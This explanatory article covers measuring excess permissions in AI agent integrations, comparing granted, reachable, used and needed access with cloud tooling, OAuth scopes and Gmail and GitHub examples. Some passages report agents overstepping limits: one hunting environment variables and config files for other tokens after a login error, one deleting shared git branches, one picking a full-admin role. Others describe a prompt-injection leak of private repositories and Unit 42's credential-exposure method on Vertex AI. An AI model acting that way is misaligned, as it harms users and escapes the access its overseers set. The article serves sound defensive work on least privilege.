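# Measuring excess permissions in AI agent integrations by comparing what was granted with what was used

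## What an agent is permitted to do, and what counts as too much

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through other software. It may read mail, edit files, change code or update business records, and it needs access for each of these. Whoever sets up the agent often grants it more access than the work requires, and the surplus is called excess permissions. Excess permissions matter when the model makes a mistake or follows a hostile instruction planted in a message it reads, because the agent can then do anything its access allows.

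Cloud platforms already look for unused access by comparing their access policies with their activity logs. Anyone who runs an agent can do the same with a list of what the agent could do and a list of what it did. Interpreting the difference takes more care than drawing up the lists, because an unused permission may still be necessary for the agent's work.

### How a tool call reaches a service

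An agent integration connects an agent to a service. It consists of a credential and the tools the agent can call. A tool is an operation with a name, a description and a set of arguments, such as "read order" with an order number. A tool server is a program that offers tools to the agent. Many tool servers follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for how agents discover and call tools. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a count of MCP servers in the tens of thousands.

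Suppose a customer asks where a parcel is. The model writes a structured request naming the tool and the order number. The application running the model sends this request to the tool server with an access token, a string that represents a set of permissions and that the server can check. If the token is valid, the tool server calls the order system using its own credential. The order system applies its own access rules and either returns the record or refuses. The application then adds the answer to the text the model reads before choosing its next action.

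The tool server's check and the order system's check can give different results. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the part of the MCP specification on access, requires a tool server to accept only tokens meant for it and forbids it to pass other tokens along. A tool server in front of a separate order system therefore needs a second credential, and that credential determines what the server can do there. An administrator who looks only at the agent's token will miss the second credential. Parkinson and colleagues treat tool servers as potentially hostile and note that a server can use the full scope of the credentials it holds.

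Authorization is also optional under the specification. A tool server that runs on the user's own machine and exchanges text directly with the application should take its credentials from its environment, which in practice means local settings, so there may be no list of scopes to consult.

### Permissions, scopes and grants

A permission is the ability to perform one kind of operation on a resource or class of resources. Reading orders and exporting them in bulk, for example, are separate permissions. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) similarly distinguishes permission to read from permission to write. A permission is different from a tool. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) explains that the tools available to an agent determine what it can invoke, while authorization determines what it may do. The order system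 can therefore refuse a call that the agent is able to make.

Services commonly bundle permissions into scopes, and an access token carries a set of scopes. This is the arrangement of OAuth 2.0, which Microsoft describes as a way for a third-party app to reach web-hosted resources on a user's behalf. Under MCP it runs roughly as follows:

1. The application calls the tool server without a token, and the server refuses. Its refusal points to the authorization server, the system that issues tokens, and should list the scopes that the call needs.
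2. The application opens a browser page on which the user approves the request.
3. The authorization server sends back a code, which the application trades for an access token.
4. The application attaches the token to every later call. If a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the tool server refuses again and should name the missing scope.

Scope names give some idea of what is inside the bundle. *Lost in Permissions* (Longo, Verna and colleagues, 2026), a study of third-party apps for Microsoft 365, describes the names as following a pattern of resource, operation and reach. For example, User.Read lets an app read the signed-in user's profile, while User.Read.All lets it read the profile of everyone in the organisation.

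A grant is the set of scopes or roles that someone gives an agent. A role is a bundle of permissions that an administrator assigns inside the service. How much a grant allows depends on whose authority the agent uses. Under delegated access, the agent acts for a signed-in user and can do no more than that user could. Under application access, it acts under its own identity, with no user present. In Microsoft's example, an app with Files.Read.All as a delegated permission can read the files its user can open, while an app with the same name as an application permission can read any file in the organisation. Users can approve delegated access to their own data, although many of the more powerful delegated permissions need an administrator's approval. Application permissions generally need it too.

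Some platforms allow finer-grained permissions. Longo and colleagues describe permissions in Microsoft Teams that apply to a single team or chat, so someone who owns two teams can give an app access to only one of them.

### The principle of least privilege

Saltzer and Schroeder also supplied the standard by which people judge a grant, that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. They added that it leaves fewer privileged programs to interact in unintended ways, and fewer to examine when someone suspects misuse. In the airline example that opens their paper, a reservation clerk can book seats and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, and a boarding clerk can also print the passenger list for his flights. The airline may want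 to keep that list from the reservation clerk so that a police request for it reaches a manager of the right rank.

Whether an agent has too much access depends largely on how its job is defined. For people, organisations have mostly based access on job title because, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), nobody could reissue a person's access for every task. An agent's task arrives as machine-readable text, so a system could in principle work out the necessary permissions when the task is assigned. The paper's evaluation supports the feasibility of this approach, but several obstacles to deployment remain.

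How much access looks excessive depends heavily on whether it is judged against an agent's job title or its current task. Parkinson and colleagues take the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub, the code-hosting service. If the user signs in with an older type of token that carries the broad "repo" scope, the assistant gets some 40 tools, 16 of them able to write, and can use them on any repository the user can access. Summarizing one repository's open issues requires only two of those tools, neither able to write, and access to only that repository. The extra access made possible a reported attack in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them. Parkinson and colleagues say that a token limited to reading the one repository would have stopped this attack. It would also have blocked the user's next request, which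 was to fix a failing build and so required writing code. *SkillScope* (2026), a paper on the reusable packages of instructions and code that agents load, makes the same point about single actions, which can be legitimate in one task and over-privileged in another.

### Four sets and the gaps between them

To measure excess, one has to keep four sets of permissions apart.

| Set | What it contains |
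|---|---|
| Granted set (G) | The permissions that someone has explicitly conferred on the agent |
| Reachable set (A) | Everything the agent can in fact do, including through inherited rights and through credentials that its tools hold |
| Exercised set (X) | The permissions that the agent used during the observation window, the period of activity under review |
| Needed set (N) | The permissions that the agent's assigned work requires, whether or not it has used them yet |

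*CreepScope* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same distinctions and explains why G and A differ in a real deployment. The agent's reach also depends on active tokens, credentials that others have delegated to it and open sessions, and an auditor has to reconstruct that reach from these. The paper's simulation has no such side routes, so the two sets coincide. Outside the simulation, A is usually larger, but it can be smaller at some points, because a delegated grant to read all files gives the agent access only to the files its user can open.

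Unused permissions (A minus X) are those the agent could use but did not. Excess permissions (A minus N) are those it could use but did not need. The shortfall (N minus A) is the set of permissions the work requires but the agent lacks.

People tend to notice missing permissions because legitimate work fails and somebody complains. Under MCP, the refusal should also name the missing scope. Excess permissions cause no such failures, so they are easier to miss. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same point when they argued that systems should deny access by default. A mistake in a mechanism that grants permission explicitly tends to cause a refusal, which people detect quickly, but a mistake in a mechanism that only lists exclusions tends to allow access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

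Excess and missing permissions both occur in practice. Longo and colleagues flagged Microsoft 365 apps that asked for organisation-wide write access without a clear link to their stated purpose, and others that lacked permissions their stated purpose called for. *Ajar* (2026) tests systems that decide which of an agent's calls go through. It scores the unneeded calls a system allows separately from the share of required calls it denies, which it terms under-provision. Scoring only the unneeded calls would reward a system that blocked everything.

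### A support assistant with 20 permissions

In an invented example, a shop runs a customer-support assistant that can use 20 permissions across a mailbox, an order system and an issue tracker. Over 90 days, it handles 1,200 tasks and uses five of those permissions: reading mail, drafting replies, reading orders, commenting on issues and exporting orders in bulk.

The assistant's assigned work requires six permissions: reading mail, drafting replies, reading orders, commenting on issues, writing the yearly order archive and reversing a mistaken refund. The last two tasks did not come up during the 90 days. The work does not require bulk export, because reading individual orders would have been enough for every task in which the assistant ran an export. The remaining 13 permissions, which include deleting mail, play no part in its work.

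| | Needed | Not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used** | 4 (read mail, draft reply, read order, comment on issue) | 1 (bulk-export orders) | 5 |
| **Unused** | 2 (write yearly order archive, reverse mistaken refund) | 13 | 15 |
| **Total** | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The assistant has no shortfall, as all six needed permissions lie within its reach. It has 15 unused permissions and 14 excess ones. These figures look reassuringly close, and the closeness is an accident of subtraction. The unused count is too high by the two permissions that the assistant needs and has not used, and too low by the one that it uses and does not need. In general, as long as there is no shortfall,

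unused − excess = (needed but unused) − (used but not needed),

which here is 15 − 14 = 2 − 1. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the total, and a report that gave only the total would look nearly right.

They do not cancel out for anyone who acts on the list. Suppose the shop cuts the grant down to the five permissions in use. This removes 13 permissions that the assistant should not have had, which is a gain, but it also creates a shortfall of two permissions that the work requires. The archive job will fail at the end of the year, and the refund reversal will fail the first time someone needs one. The cut also keeps bulk export, which is unneeded and arguably the permission most useful to an attacker, since one call returns every customer's orders.

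Whether a permission counts as needed depends on the span of work being judged. None of the 1,200 tasks required the archive permission, so it was excess on each of them, but it is needed for the assistant's whole assignment. A shop that issues one standing grant has to judge by the assignment, while one that could issue a fresh token for each task might withhold the archive permission until the day the job runs, which would shrink the set of permissions needed for an ordinary enquiry. Zhou and Zhang add that a task's requirements also depend on the plan the agent picks for it.

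An auditor at the shop can fill in only the right-hand column of the table. A complete list of what the assistant can reach, together with a complete log, yields 5 used and 15 unused, but neither source shows how each row splits into needed and not needed. The auditor can therefore observe A minus X, but not A minus N, which is what they want to measure.

Researchers who report an exact amount of excess have usually defined the set of needed permissions themselves. Yu and colleagues wrote 12 short workflows backward from an intended end state and attached one required permission to each step. They call the result a controlled construction, not real-world ground truth. *Ajar* relies on labels that mark each candidate call as allow or deny. The shop has no such labels, only 90 days of logs and a description of the assistant's duties, which may not mention the archive.

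## How cloud platforms find unused permissions

The administrator of a large cloud account faces the shop auditor's problem on a larger scale. People, programs and virtual machines hold permissions under a system called identity and access management (IAM), and the platform checks their requests against those permissions. The provider therefore has both the policies and the record of use. Amazon and Google offer tools that compare the two, and until recently Microsoft offered one that expressed the difference as a score.

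### Amazon: policies against last-access records

In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a role is an identity that a person or program takes on, and the policies attached to it list what it may do. The tool that looks for unused access is IAM Access Analyzer. It works as follows:

1. An administrator creates an analyzer for one account or a whole organisation and sets a tracking period. In AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer updates*, the post that launched the feature, the default is 90 days.
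2. The analyzer reads the policies attached to each role and works out which services and which actions they allow. An action is a single operation, such as fetching a stored file.
3. It looks up when the role last used those services and actions.
4. If the last use lies further back than the tracking period, it reports a finding.

The findings cover roles with no activity, unused passwords and access keys, and permissions that an active role has not used. Only the most recent use matters, so a permission that a role used once, 89 days ago, counts as used just as much as one it uses every minute.

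According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*, the analyzer can report unused access to any service, but it reports unused actions only for a published list of services and actions. For anything not on the list, if a role only reads records, the analyzer will show the service as used and won't report the role's unused permission to delete them. If the shop's mailbox, order system and issue tracker all recorded use by service only, the audit would find no unused permissions, because the assistant used all three during the 90 days. An audit of each permission finds 15.

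The analyzer can also draft narrower policies. AWS's *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations* describes a role with three policies. The first gives read-only access to Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The role never used it, so the analyzer recommends detaching the policy. The second gives read-only access to S3, AWS's file storage, through broad patterns such as every action beginning with "Get". The draft replaces these patterns with a narrower list based on the role's activity. The third allows four listing operations on Lambda, a service that runs code, from anywhere except one internet address. The draft keeps the two operations the role used, along with the address condition. An administrator still has to review the drafts, create the new policies and detach the old ones.

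These drafts remove operations but don't narrow the resources a role can reach. In the example, the old storage policy and its replacement both apply to every resource, so a role that had read only one storage bucket could still read them all. This matters for agents, as in the GitHub attack that Parkinson and colleagues describe, where the token was dangerous because it covered too many repositories. An audit by operation would have left the agent's permission to read repositories in place because the agent used it.

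AWS warns that necessary access can look unused. With a 28-day tracking period, the permissions of a role that runs month-end backups can show up as unused after day 29. A deployment pipeline may need its permissions again only when somebody changes or deletes what it built, and disaster-recovery roles may go unused indefinitely. An administrator who knows the access is needed can archive the finding, which takes it off the active list, and can write rules that archive similar ones. At the shop, someone who remembered the yearly order archive could protect that permission by archiving the finding.

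The unused-access analysis also starts from a list closer to the granted set than to the reachable set, because it takes possible actions from the policies attached to the identity. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* describes a separate analyzer for internal access that combines those policies with resource policies and organisation-wide limits. An organisation-wide limit may already block a permission that the unused-access analysis reports as unused, and a resource policy may allow access that the analysis does not list.

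AWS also runs the comparison inside Security Hub, its service for collecting security findings. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a fixed 90-day period and a new evaluation every 24 hours. If an administrator removes some of the unused permissions but the policy is still too broad, Security Hub closes the old finding and opens a new one. If the identity uses an unused permission even once, for any reason, the finding resolves automatically. If a planted instruction led the shop's assistant to delete one message, "delete mail" would no longer be listed as unused, even though the deletion would be a reason to take the permission away.

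Netflix automated the removal step before AWS offered any of this. Its open-source tool Repokid, released in 2017, used AWS's last-access data to remove permissions for unused services from roles' policies.

### Google: predicting what an identity will need

Google's IAM recommender compares granted and used permissions for each role (again, a bundle of permissions) that an identity holds. *Under the hood* (Yadav and Zhang, 2020) describes a system that replays authorization logs each day against the latest snapshot of the policies. The system accounts for inheritance, since a resource in Google Cloud takes on the policies of the project or folder above it. It produces a "policy insight", which lists the permissions in the role that the identity used in the past 90 days, or since it received the role if that was more recent.

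Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* defines use broadly. Besides direct calls, it includes permissions that the web console exercises in the background. Someone who edits a virtual machine in the console, for example, also uses the permission to view its settings, because the console displays them. Checking whether one holds a permission, through a method Google provides for this, also counts as using it, so an agent that checked all its permissions before starting work would appear to use every one of them.

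A policy insight can take up to 10 days to appear for a new role. By default, a recommendation to change the role requires 90 days of usage data. According to Google Cloud's *Configure role recommendation generation*, an administrator can shorten this period to 60 or 30 days, but only for recommendations about projects, and a shorter period may make recommendations less accurate.

Even 90 days can miss things. Wang and Yadav (2019), in *Exploring the machine learning models behind Cloud IAM Recommender*, mention people who go on holiday and scheduled jobs that run very rarely. Google's answer is a model that takes the permissions an identity used in the last 90 days and predicts which others it is likely to need. The model learns from two kinds of evidence:

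- Permissions that many users exercise together. If people who use A and B often use C as well, the model may suggest C for someone who has used only A and B.
- Permissions that Google's own staff bundled into the same predefined role, which suggests that they belong to the same work.

It also converts permission names into points in a mathematical space, where names with similar meanings lie close together. For example, the permission to view a dataset in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, ends up near the permission to list its tables. Before training, Google removes user identifiers and rare usage patterns so that nobody can identify an individual. Removing the rare patterns probably makes the model weakest on unusual jobs, where a 90-day record is most likely to be misleading.

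In Google Cloud's example, a program's account holds the Editor role, which contains 5,069 permissions. Over 90 days the account used four of them, which allow it to create, delete, read and list stored files. The model adds a fifth, the permission to read basic information about the project. The recommender then proposes replacing Editor with a role for managing stored files, which includes all five permissions and leaves out thousands of others.

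Finding the replacement is a mathematical problem in its own right. Let X be the permissions that the identity exercised and P those that the model predicts it will need. The recommender has to find roles R₁ to Rₖ that between them contain both:

X ∪ P ⊆ R₁ ∪ … ∪ Rₖ

Many combinations of roles can usually cover the necessary permissions, but some grant more excess permissions than others. Yadav and Zhang point out that finding the smallest number of roles is equivalent to set cover, an NP-complete problem, which means that no known method solves every case quickly as the number of roles grows. The recommender uses a cost function to find candidates, ranks them by security risk and picks the least risky. To save work, it also looks for patterns that recur across an organisation's projects.

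Sometimes no existing role fits well. In another of Google Cloud's examples, a user has an administrator role for Cloud Trace, a monitoring service, and has used four of the role's more than 10 permissions. A custom role could contain just those four, while switching to the nearest predefined role would remove only one permission in the sample output. However, the customer has to maintain custom roles, and the recommender stops proposing new ones once an organisation has 100 or a project has 25.

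The replacement includes everything in X. Wang and Yadav present this as a safety feature, since no recommendation removes access that someone has used. It also means the model can correct only one of the two errors in the shop's table. A similar model might restore the permission to reverse a refund if other accounts that read orders and comment on issues often reverse refunds. It would be less likely to restore the yearly archive permission, which few accounts use in any 90-day period. It could never remove bulk export, because the assistant has used it.

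Neither of Google's two engineering posts gives a figure for how often the predictions are right. Yadav and Zhang say that automated checks compare new recommendations with baselines and halt the pipeline if the two differ too much, and that the system generates and re-validates hundreds of millions of recommendations a day. It would be more useful to know what share of removed permissions customers later had to restore.

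Google also looks for one kind of indirect access. A service account, an identity that belongs to a program, may have permission to act as a second service account, which may in turn be able to act as a third. The recommender lists the accounts that the first account could impersonate in this way and notes whether it used any impersonation permission in the past 90 days. If it did, Google does not recommend removing that access, because the program may depend on it. An agent gains access in a similar way when it calls a tool server that has its own credential, but this link may exist only in the tool server's settings, where a check of IAM roles would not find it.

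### Microsoft's Permission Creep Index

Microsoft's score began at CloudKnox, a security company whose product became Microsoft Entra Permissions Management. According to eWeek, CloudKnox described a "privilege creep index" that compared how many privileges an identity had with how many it used. The company started by building an activity profile for each identity and resource, according to Help Net Security's *CloudKnox granted patents related to the CloudKnox Cloud Security Platform*.

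Microsoft renamed it the Permission Creep Index. Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions (FAQs)* defines it as a measure of risk that comes from comparing permissions granted with permissions exercised, and says that the product recalculated it every hour. The score ran from 0 to 100. Microsoft's *View key statistics and data about your authorization system* names its two inputs, high-risk permissions, such as the ability to change or delete information, and the number of resources that the identity can reach. It describes three bands:

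| Score | Microsoft's description |
|---|---|
| 0–33 | Few high-risk permissions, all permissions in use, low resource reach |
| 34–67 | Some high-risk permissions that the user does use, or medium resource reach |
| 68–100 | Many unused high-risk permissions and high resource reach |

Microsoft's documentation gives these inputs and bands but no formula, so nobody could use it to calculate a score for the shop's assistant. Some identities fit none of the bands well, such as one with many unused high-risk permissions on a single resource. The score also measures more than unused access, since an identity that uses its high-risk permissions can still land in the middle band. Someone could not tell how much of a score of 60 came from unused permissions and how much from reach.

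Microsoft has retired Entra Permissions Management, the product that computed the index. In *Important change announcement*, Dadzie (2025) told customers in April 2025 that Microsoft would stop selling the product and retire it that autumn, and the retirement date later moved to 1 November. He also said that customers of Defender for Cloud, Microsoft's broader cloud security product, could keep using the index there. But in December 2025, Microsoft's *What's new in Defender for Cloud features* announced the index's removal from that product too, and a February 2026 entry confirmed that it no longer appeared in recommendations.

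Defender for Cloud still compares permissions with use, but without the score. It now considers an identity inactive if its role assignments have gone unused for 90 days, whereas it previously looked for 45 days without a sign-in. It does not treat identities less than 90 days old as inactive. For an agent, use of role assignments is better evidence than sign-ins, because an agent may sign in every day and never use most of the permissions its roles grant. Customers who relied on the old product to automatically delete permissions unused for 90 days had to find another tool.

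### What the tools leave out

Each provider documents access that its comparison does not cover.

| Tool | Documented gaps |
|---|---|
| IAM Access Analyzer (AWS) | Roles that AWS services own; unused actions outside the supported list |
| IAM recommender (Google Cloud) | Roles that carry a condition; roles on most kinds of individual resource; access through access control lists or through the separate roles in Kubernetes, a system for running software in containers; most roles of the accounts that Google's own services use |
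| Defender for Cloud (Microsoft) | On AWS, serverless and compute identities when it looks for inactivity, and single sign-on identities unless the customer turns on log collection; on Google Cloud, everything unless the customer turns on log collection |

Some of these gaps are likely to affect agents. An agent that runs on a cloud server or as a serverless function may use the kind of identity that Defender for Cloud skips when it looks for inactivity on AWS. Google excludes conditional roles, and administrators make a Google Cloud role expire by adding a condition. A temporary role for an agent will therefore get no policy insight, even though temporary roles are good practice.

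### What the method assumes about an identity

All of these tools treat past activity as the main evidence of need. A patent claim reproduced on USPTO.report goes further, describing a system that decides whether to revoke access based on monitored activity, regardless of the user's role. Judging need from past activity works only if the identity's duties stay much the same, each credential belongs to one actor, and the logs are complete. Agents make each of these assumptions less reliable, though to different degrees.

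Microsoft's *Phase 2*, a guide for users of the retired product, advised starting with non-human identities when cutting permissions. Their activity varies less from day to day, so a cut is less likely to disrupt anything. That makes sense for a nightly script, whose calls are fixed in its code. An agent is also non-human, but its calls depend on the request and, as Zhou and Zhang note, on the plan it happens to pick. A new model or a reworded tool description can change those calls while the credential and its permissions stay the same.

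This problem is more serious when an assistant's work varies more. The shop's assistant handled 1,200 tasks that were probably much alike, so the permissions it used are a fair guide to what it needs for ordinary work, though not for the yearly archive. Parkinson and colleagues' coding assistant is a harder case because its needs changed from one request to the next.

The assumption of one actor per credential fails more completely. If a support assistant and a returns assistant both reach the order system through the same tool server, the order system may receive only the tool server's credential. If the returns assistant reverses refunds every day, an audit of that credential will list refund reversal as used even if the support assistant never reverses one, and both assistants will keep every permission that either of them uses.

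Measures for shared roles depend on telling the users apart. Moolrajani (2023), in *Reducing AWS Permission Explosion*, proposed a utilization ratio for a permission in a role that several people hold. It draws on two fractions:

- the median number of days on which users exercised the permission, out of all days in the period
- the number of users who exercised it, out of all users with the role

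If two of the 10 people with a role use a permission, the second fraction is 0.2, which suggests that the other eight don't need it. When people reach the order system through a shared tool server, the system records them all as one user. The fraction is then 1 for every permission that anyone uses, so it no longer shows who doesn't need the permission.

Cloud platforms can keep nearly complete records of permission use because their own authorization systems decide each request. Yadav and Zhang, who put Google's volume at hundreds of millions of requests a second, still mention gaps in the data from outages. An agent, by contrast, often works across services that no single provider controls. The shop's mailbox might record every message the assistant opens, while its issue tracker records only changes. Any permission the assistant uses without leaving a record will look unused, and removing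 it could break the assistant's work the same day.

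## Why agents are given more access than they need

The right response to excess permissions depends on why they were granted. Some excess is unavoidable because even the narrowest scopes the provider offers allow more than the work requires. The customer's only options are then to ask the provider to split the scope or to put an intermediary between the agent and the service to limit access. Other excess is avoidable because a narrower option existed and nobody chose it. An administrator can remove this excess the same day an audit finds it.

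Some arithmetic separates the two. Write F(g) for the footprint of a grant g, meaning every operation that the grant authorises. Among the grants that cover the needed set N, find the one that leaves the smallest surplus:

unavoidable excess = smallest |F(g) − N| among grants g with N ⊆ F(g)

avoidable excess = |A − N| − unavoidable excess

This measure assumes that the grant is the agent's only source of access. It also counts permissions without weighting them by risk, so two grants can have the same number of unused permissions but pose very different dangers.

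### Drafting a reply in Gmail

The shop's support assistant drafts replies for an employee to check and send. Suppose its mailbox is a Gmail account. Google lists 14 scopes for Gmail, and going by their descriptions, none of them lets an app write drafts without also letting it send mail. Five of the 14 show the pattern:

| Scope | Read messages | Write drafts | Send mail | Permanently delete any message |
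|---|---|---|---|---|
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes | No |
| gmail.compose | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Full mailbox access | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A Gmail app can get permission to send email without permission to draft it, but permission to draft includes permission to send. Add-ons, which run inside Gmail while the user has them open, also can't get permission to draft without permission to send.

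The assistant could work with gmail.readonly and gmail.compose, but gmail.compose also allows sending mail. If sending mail is one of the 13 permissions that the assistant neither uses nor needs, then at least one of its 14 excess permissions is unavoidable. The permission to delete customers' messages is avoidable because neither scope includes it.

The one permission the shop can't remove, sending messages, matters because strangers write the messages the assistant reads. An instruction planted in one of them could make the assistant send a customer's order details to another address. With a drafting-only scope, that message would wait in the drafts folder until an employee looked at it.

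The shop could connect the model to Gmail through a tool server that offers a "draft reply" tool but no "send" tool. The model could then no longer send mail by calling a tool, but the server's token would still allow sending. Whether the shop should count sending as reachable depends on how far it trusts the server. Parkinson and colleagues would count it, because they treat tool servers as potentially hostile.

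### GitHub's "repo" scope

GitHub's older "classic" tokens carry scopes from a fixed list. GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps* describes the "repo" scope as full access to public and private repositories, including reading and writing code. The scope also covers webhooks (automatic notifications to other systems), invitations, collaborators and an organisation's team memberships. The list has a narrower scope for public repositories only and others for a few side matters, such as the status labels on a commit, but none that gives read-only access to private code.

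GitHub's own MCP server shows how much this one scope opens. In the documentation for version 1.4.0, from June 2026, GitHub (2026) lists the scope that each tool requires. Among the tools that are on by default, "repo" is enough for 38:

| Group of tools | Read only | Able to write |
|---|---|---|
| Repositories | 13 | 6 |
| Pull requests (proposed code changes) | 3 | 7 |
| Issues | 5 | 3 |
| Users | 1 | 0 |
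| Total | 22 | 16 |

For 21 of the 22 read-only tools, "repo" is the only scope listed as sufficient. A user who wants an agent to read the issues in a private repository therefore has to give it a token that can also merge code and delete files. The documentation lists "repo" among the minimum scopes even though it advises users to grant only necessary permissions.

This excess is unavoidable for someone limited to classic tokens, but someone who can use another kind of credential can avoid most of it. GitHub's fine-grained tokens can be limited to read access on one repository. A GitHub App, a registered integration with its own permissions, can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions, as Parkinson and colleagues note. GitHub advises developers to consider an App instead. An auditor who reports unavoidable excess should therefore state which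 credentials the comparison included.

A fine-grained token can be more awkward to use than a broader classic token. GitHub (2026) explains, in a post on changes to its MCP server, that the server reads a classic token's scopes at startup and hides the tools the token can't use. With a fine-grained token, the server shows every tool, and GitHub's API rejects any calls the token doesn't permit. An agent with the fine-grained token may therefore try tools that fail, which makes the safer token look faulty.

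Users can also start the server in read-only mode or name the individual tools it should offer. These settings limit what the agent can call through the server but don't reduce the token's permissions. When the server runs on the user's own machine, the token is usually stored in an environment variable or a settings file, where an agent that can run shell commands might find it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a post about the company's coding agent, describes an example adapted from an internal incident log, in which an agent hit a login error partway through a task and began searching environment variables and configuration files for other tokens.

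### One team or the whole organisation

Apps access mail, files, chats and other data in Microsoft 365 through the Microsoft Graph interface. Its permissions differ in which operations they allow and in how much data they cover, from the whole organisation down to a single team, as with the Teams permissions that Longo and colleagues describe.

Suppose an organisation has 400 teams and wants an agent to summarise the messages of one. An organisation-wide permission would also let the agent read the messages of the other 399, while a single-team permission would not. Both permissions allow the same operation, so an audit that counts operations would score them the same.

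Approving an agent team by team can avoid excess access, but it takes more work. An agent that serves 30 teams needs 30 approvals, and another whenever a new team wants it, while organisation-wide permission needs one approval from an administrator.

How an agent runs also limits the choice of permissions. An agent that works overnight with no user present needs application access, which isn't restricted to what one user's account can reach. Switching an agent from running with a user present to running on a schedule can therefore greatly expand its access without changing its task.

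### Why finer scopes help only up to a point

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that however finely providers split their scopes, a scope can't match a task. The paper distinguishes an operator, such as "transfer money", from an operation, which also includes the operands, here the amount and the recipient. If a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the bank can only ask whether the agent may make transfers, and the user has to agree or give up on the task. The resulting token doesn't specify the amount or the recipient, so the bank can't distinguish the transfer the user wanted from one requested by a planted instruction.

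A bank could offer a scope for transfers up to $500, but Sharma and colleagues object that the number of scopes multiplies with each operand. To cover every combination of order and refund amount at the shop, with 10,000 orders and 50 bands of amounts, the order system would need 10,000 × 50 = 500,000 scopes. Each band would still include amounts that nobody asked for. Some operands don't even exist when the user gives consent. An agent told to pay a quarter of one bank balance into another account learns the amount only after it checks the balance at the first bank.

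Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension, lets an app ask for permission with specific values attached. According to Sharma and colleagues, each call would still need its own authorization, and users who face many such requests tend to turn on automatic approval.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the claim on 100 ordinary tasks and 634 adversarial calls. Some of the adversarial calls used the right tool but changed its arguments, for example to redirect a payment, and authorization by operator let all of these through. In the researchers' alternative, each server works out from the user's written request which call to expect, and uses signed records to check where the values came from. This method accepted all 100 tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls.

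These results are stronger evidence against scopes than for the proposed replacement. Sharma and colleagues built the benchmark themselves and assume that the user's request is unambiguous. The replacement also requires every server to have a language model that translates the request correctly, and few services work that way now.

They also call the mismatch structural rather than a matter of granularity, which seems too strong for some operands. Users can often name in advance the repository an agent may read or the team whose messages it may summarise, and GitHub's fine-grained tokens and the single-team permissions in Teams already let them limit a grant this way. Amounts, recipients and computed values are much harder to specify beforehand.

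The shop's figure of 14 excess permissions doesn't include this kind of excess. The shop counts "read order" as one needed permission, although it gives access to all 10,000 orders and a typical enquiry concerns only one. If the shop counted access to each order as a separate permission, a typical enquiry would involve 9,999 unneeded permissions.

### How avoidable excess builds up

Saltzer and Schroeder observed that people notice missing permissions sooner than extra ones, which explains much avoidable excess. Access therefore tends to grow over months. Suppose a shop trims its assistant to the five permissions it uses, and a refund reversal then fails. An employee gives the assistant a general "order manager" role, the reversal goes through, and the assistant keeps the role's other permissions. When a permission falls out of use, no failure prompts anyone to remove it.

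Whoever sets up an agent also has to guess what work it will do. Even if the guess is right, a standing grant that covers all of that work includes more than most single tasks need. The shop's assistant needs six permissions overall, but an ordinary enquiry might use three (reading the mail, reading the order and drafting a reply). Guessing is harder for a company that sells a ready-made integration, because it has to cover the tasks of customers it has never met.

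Under OAuth, the user usually consents once, when connecting the app. A developer who leaves out a scope and later needs it must send the user back through the approval page. GitHub reminds developers that the user can refuse there. Asking for everything at the start avoids that risk, though developers have less reason to do this with MCP, which allows further scopes to be requested during use.

Providers discourage broad requests to some extent. Google tells developers that users more readily grant limited, clearly described scopes, and it requires more checks for riskier ones. An app that stores data from "restricted" scopes on its own servers must pass a security assessment. This gives developers a reason to ask for less, but probably a weak one in the assistant's case, because reading mail already requires a restricted scope and full mailbox access is in the same category.

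Agents also inherit access from people. An agent that acts for an employee gets all the access the employee needs for a whole job, even if the agent is doing a single task. In one resulting incident, which Anthropic described in March 2026 from its incident log, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote git branches, which are lines of work stored on a shared server. In a version that Anthropic adapted from the log, a user asked for old branches to be cleaned up. The agent listed the branches on the server, chose some by a name pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

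The misreading was the model's mistake, but the agent's credential let it damage work on a shared server. If the credential had allowed no changes there, the server would have refused the change. Anthropic doesn't describe the credential's scopes or how much work was lost, so the excess may have been unavoidable, because an agent that uploads code has to write to the server, and a scope like GitHub's "repo" allows writing to any branch the user can change.

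Agents can also grant too much access themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which someone asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, and an automated check blocked the attempt.

### Broad defaults in Vertex AI

Many customers never choose their agent's permissions, because the platform sets them by default. *Double Agents*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examines such a default in Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI systems. The OECD's AI incident monitor has an entry dated 31 March 2026, titled *Google Cloud Vertex AI Agents Exploited Due to Excessive Default Permissions*.

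An agent deployed on Vertex AI's Agent Engine ran by default under a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages so that its service can reach the customer's resources. Unit 42's researchers proceeded as follows:

1. They built an agent containing a tool designed to expose credentials, and deployed it in a controlled environment.
2. When anyone called the agent, the tool asked Google's metadata service, which gives running programs information about themselves, for the service agent's credentials.
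3. With those credentials the researchers could read the data in every storage bucket in the customer's project.
4. The same credentials opened private Google repositories, from which they downloaded software images that ordinary customer accounts could not reach.

The account's permission to read every bucket was excessive and avoidable. Google recommends that customers replace the default account with their own, which they can limit to the permissions the agent requires. Customers who accepted the default got the broader access without choosing it.

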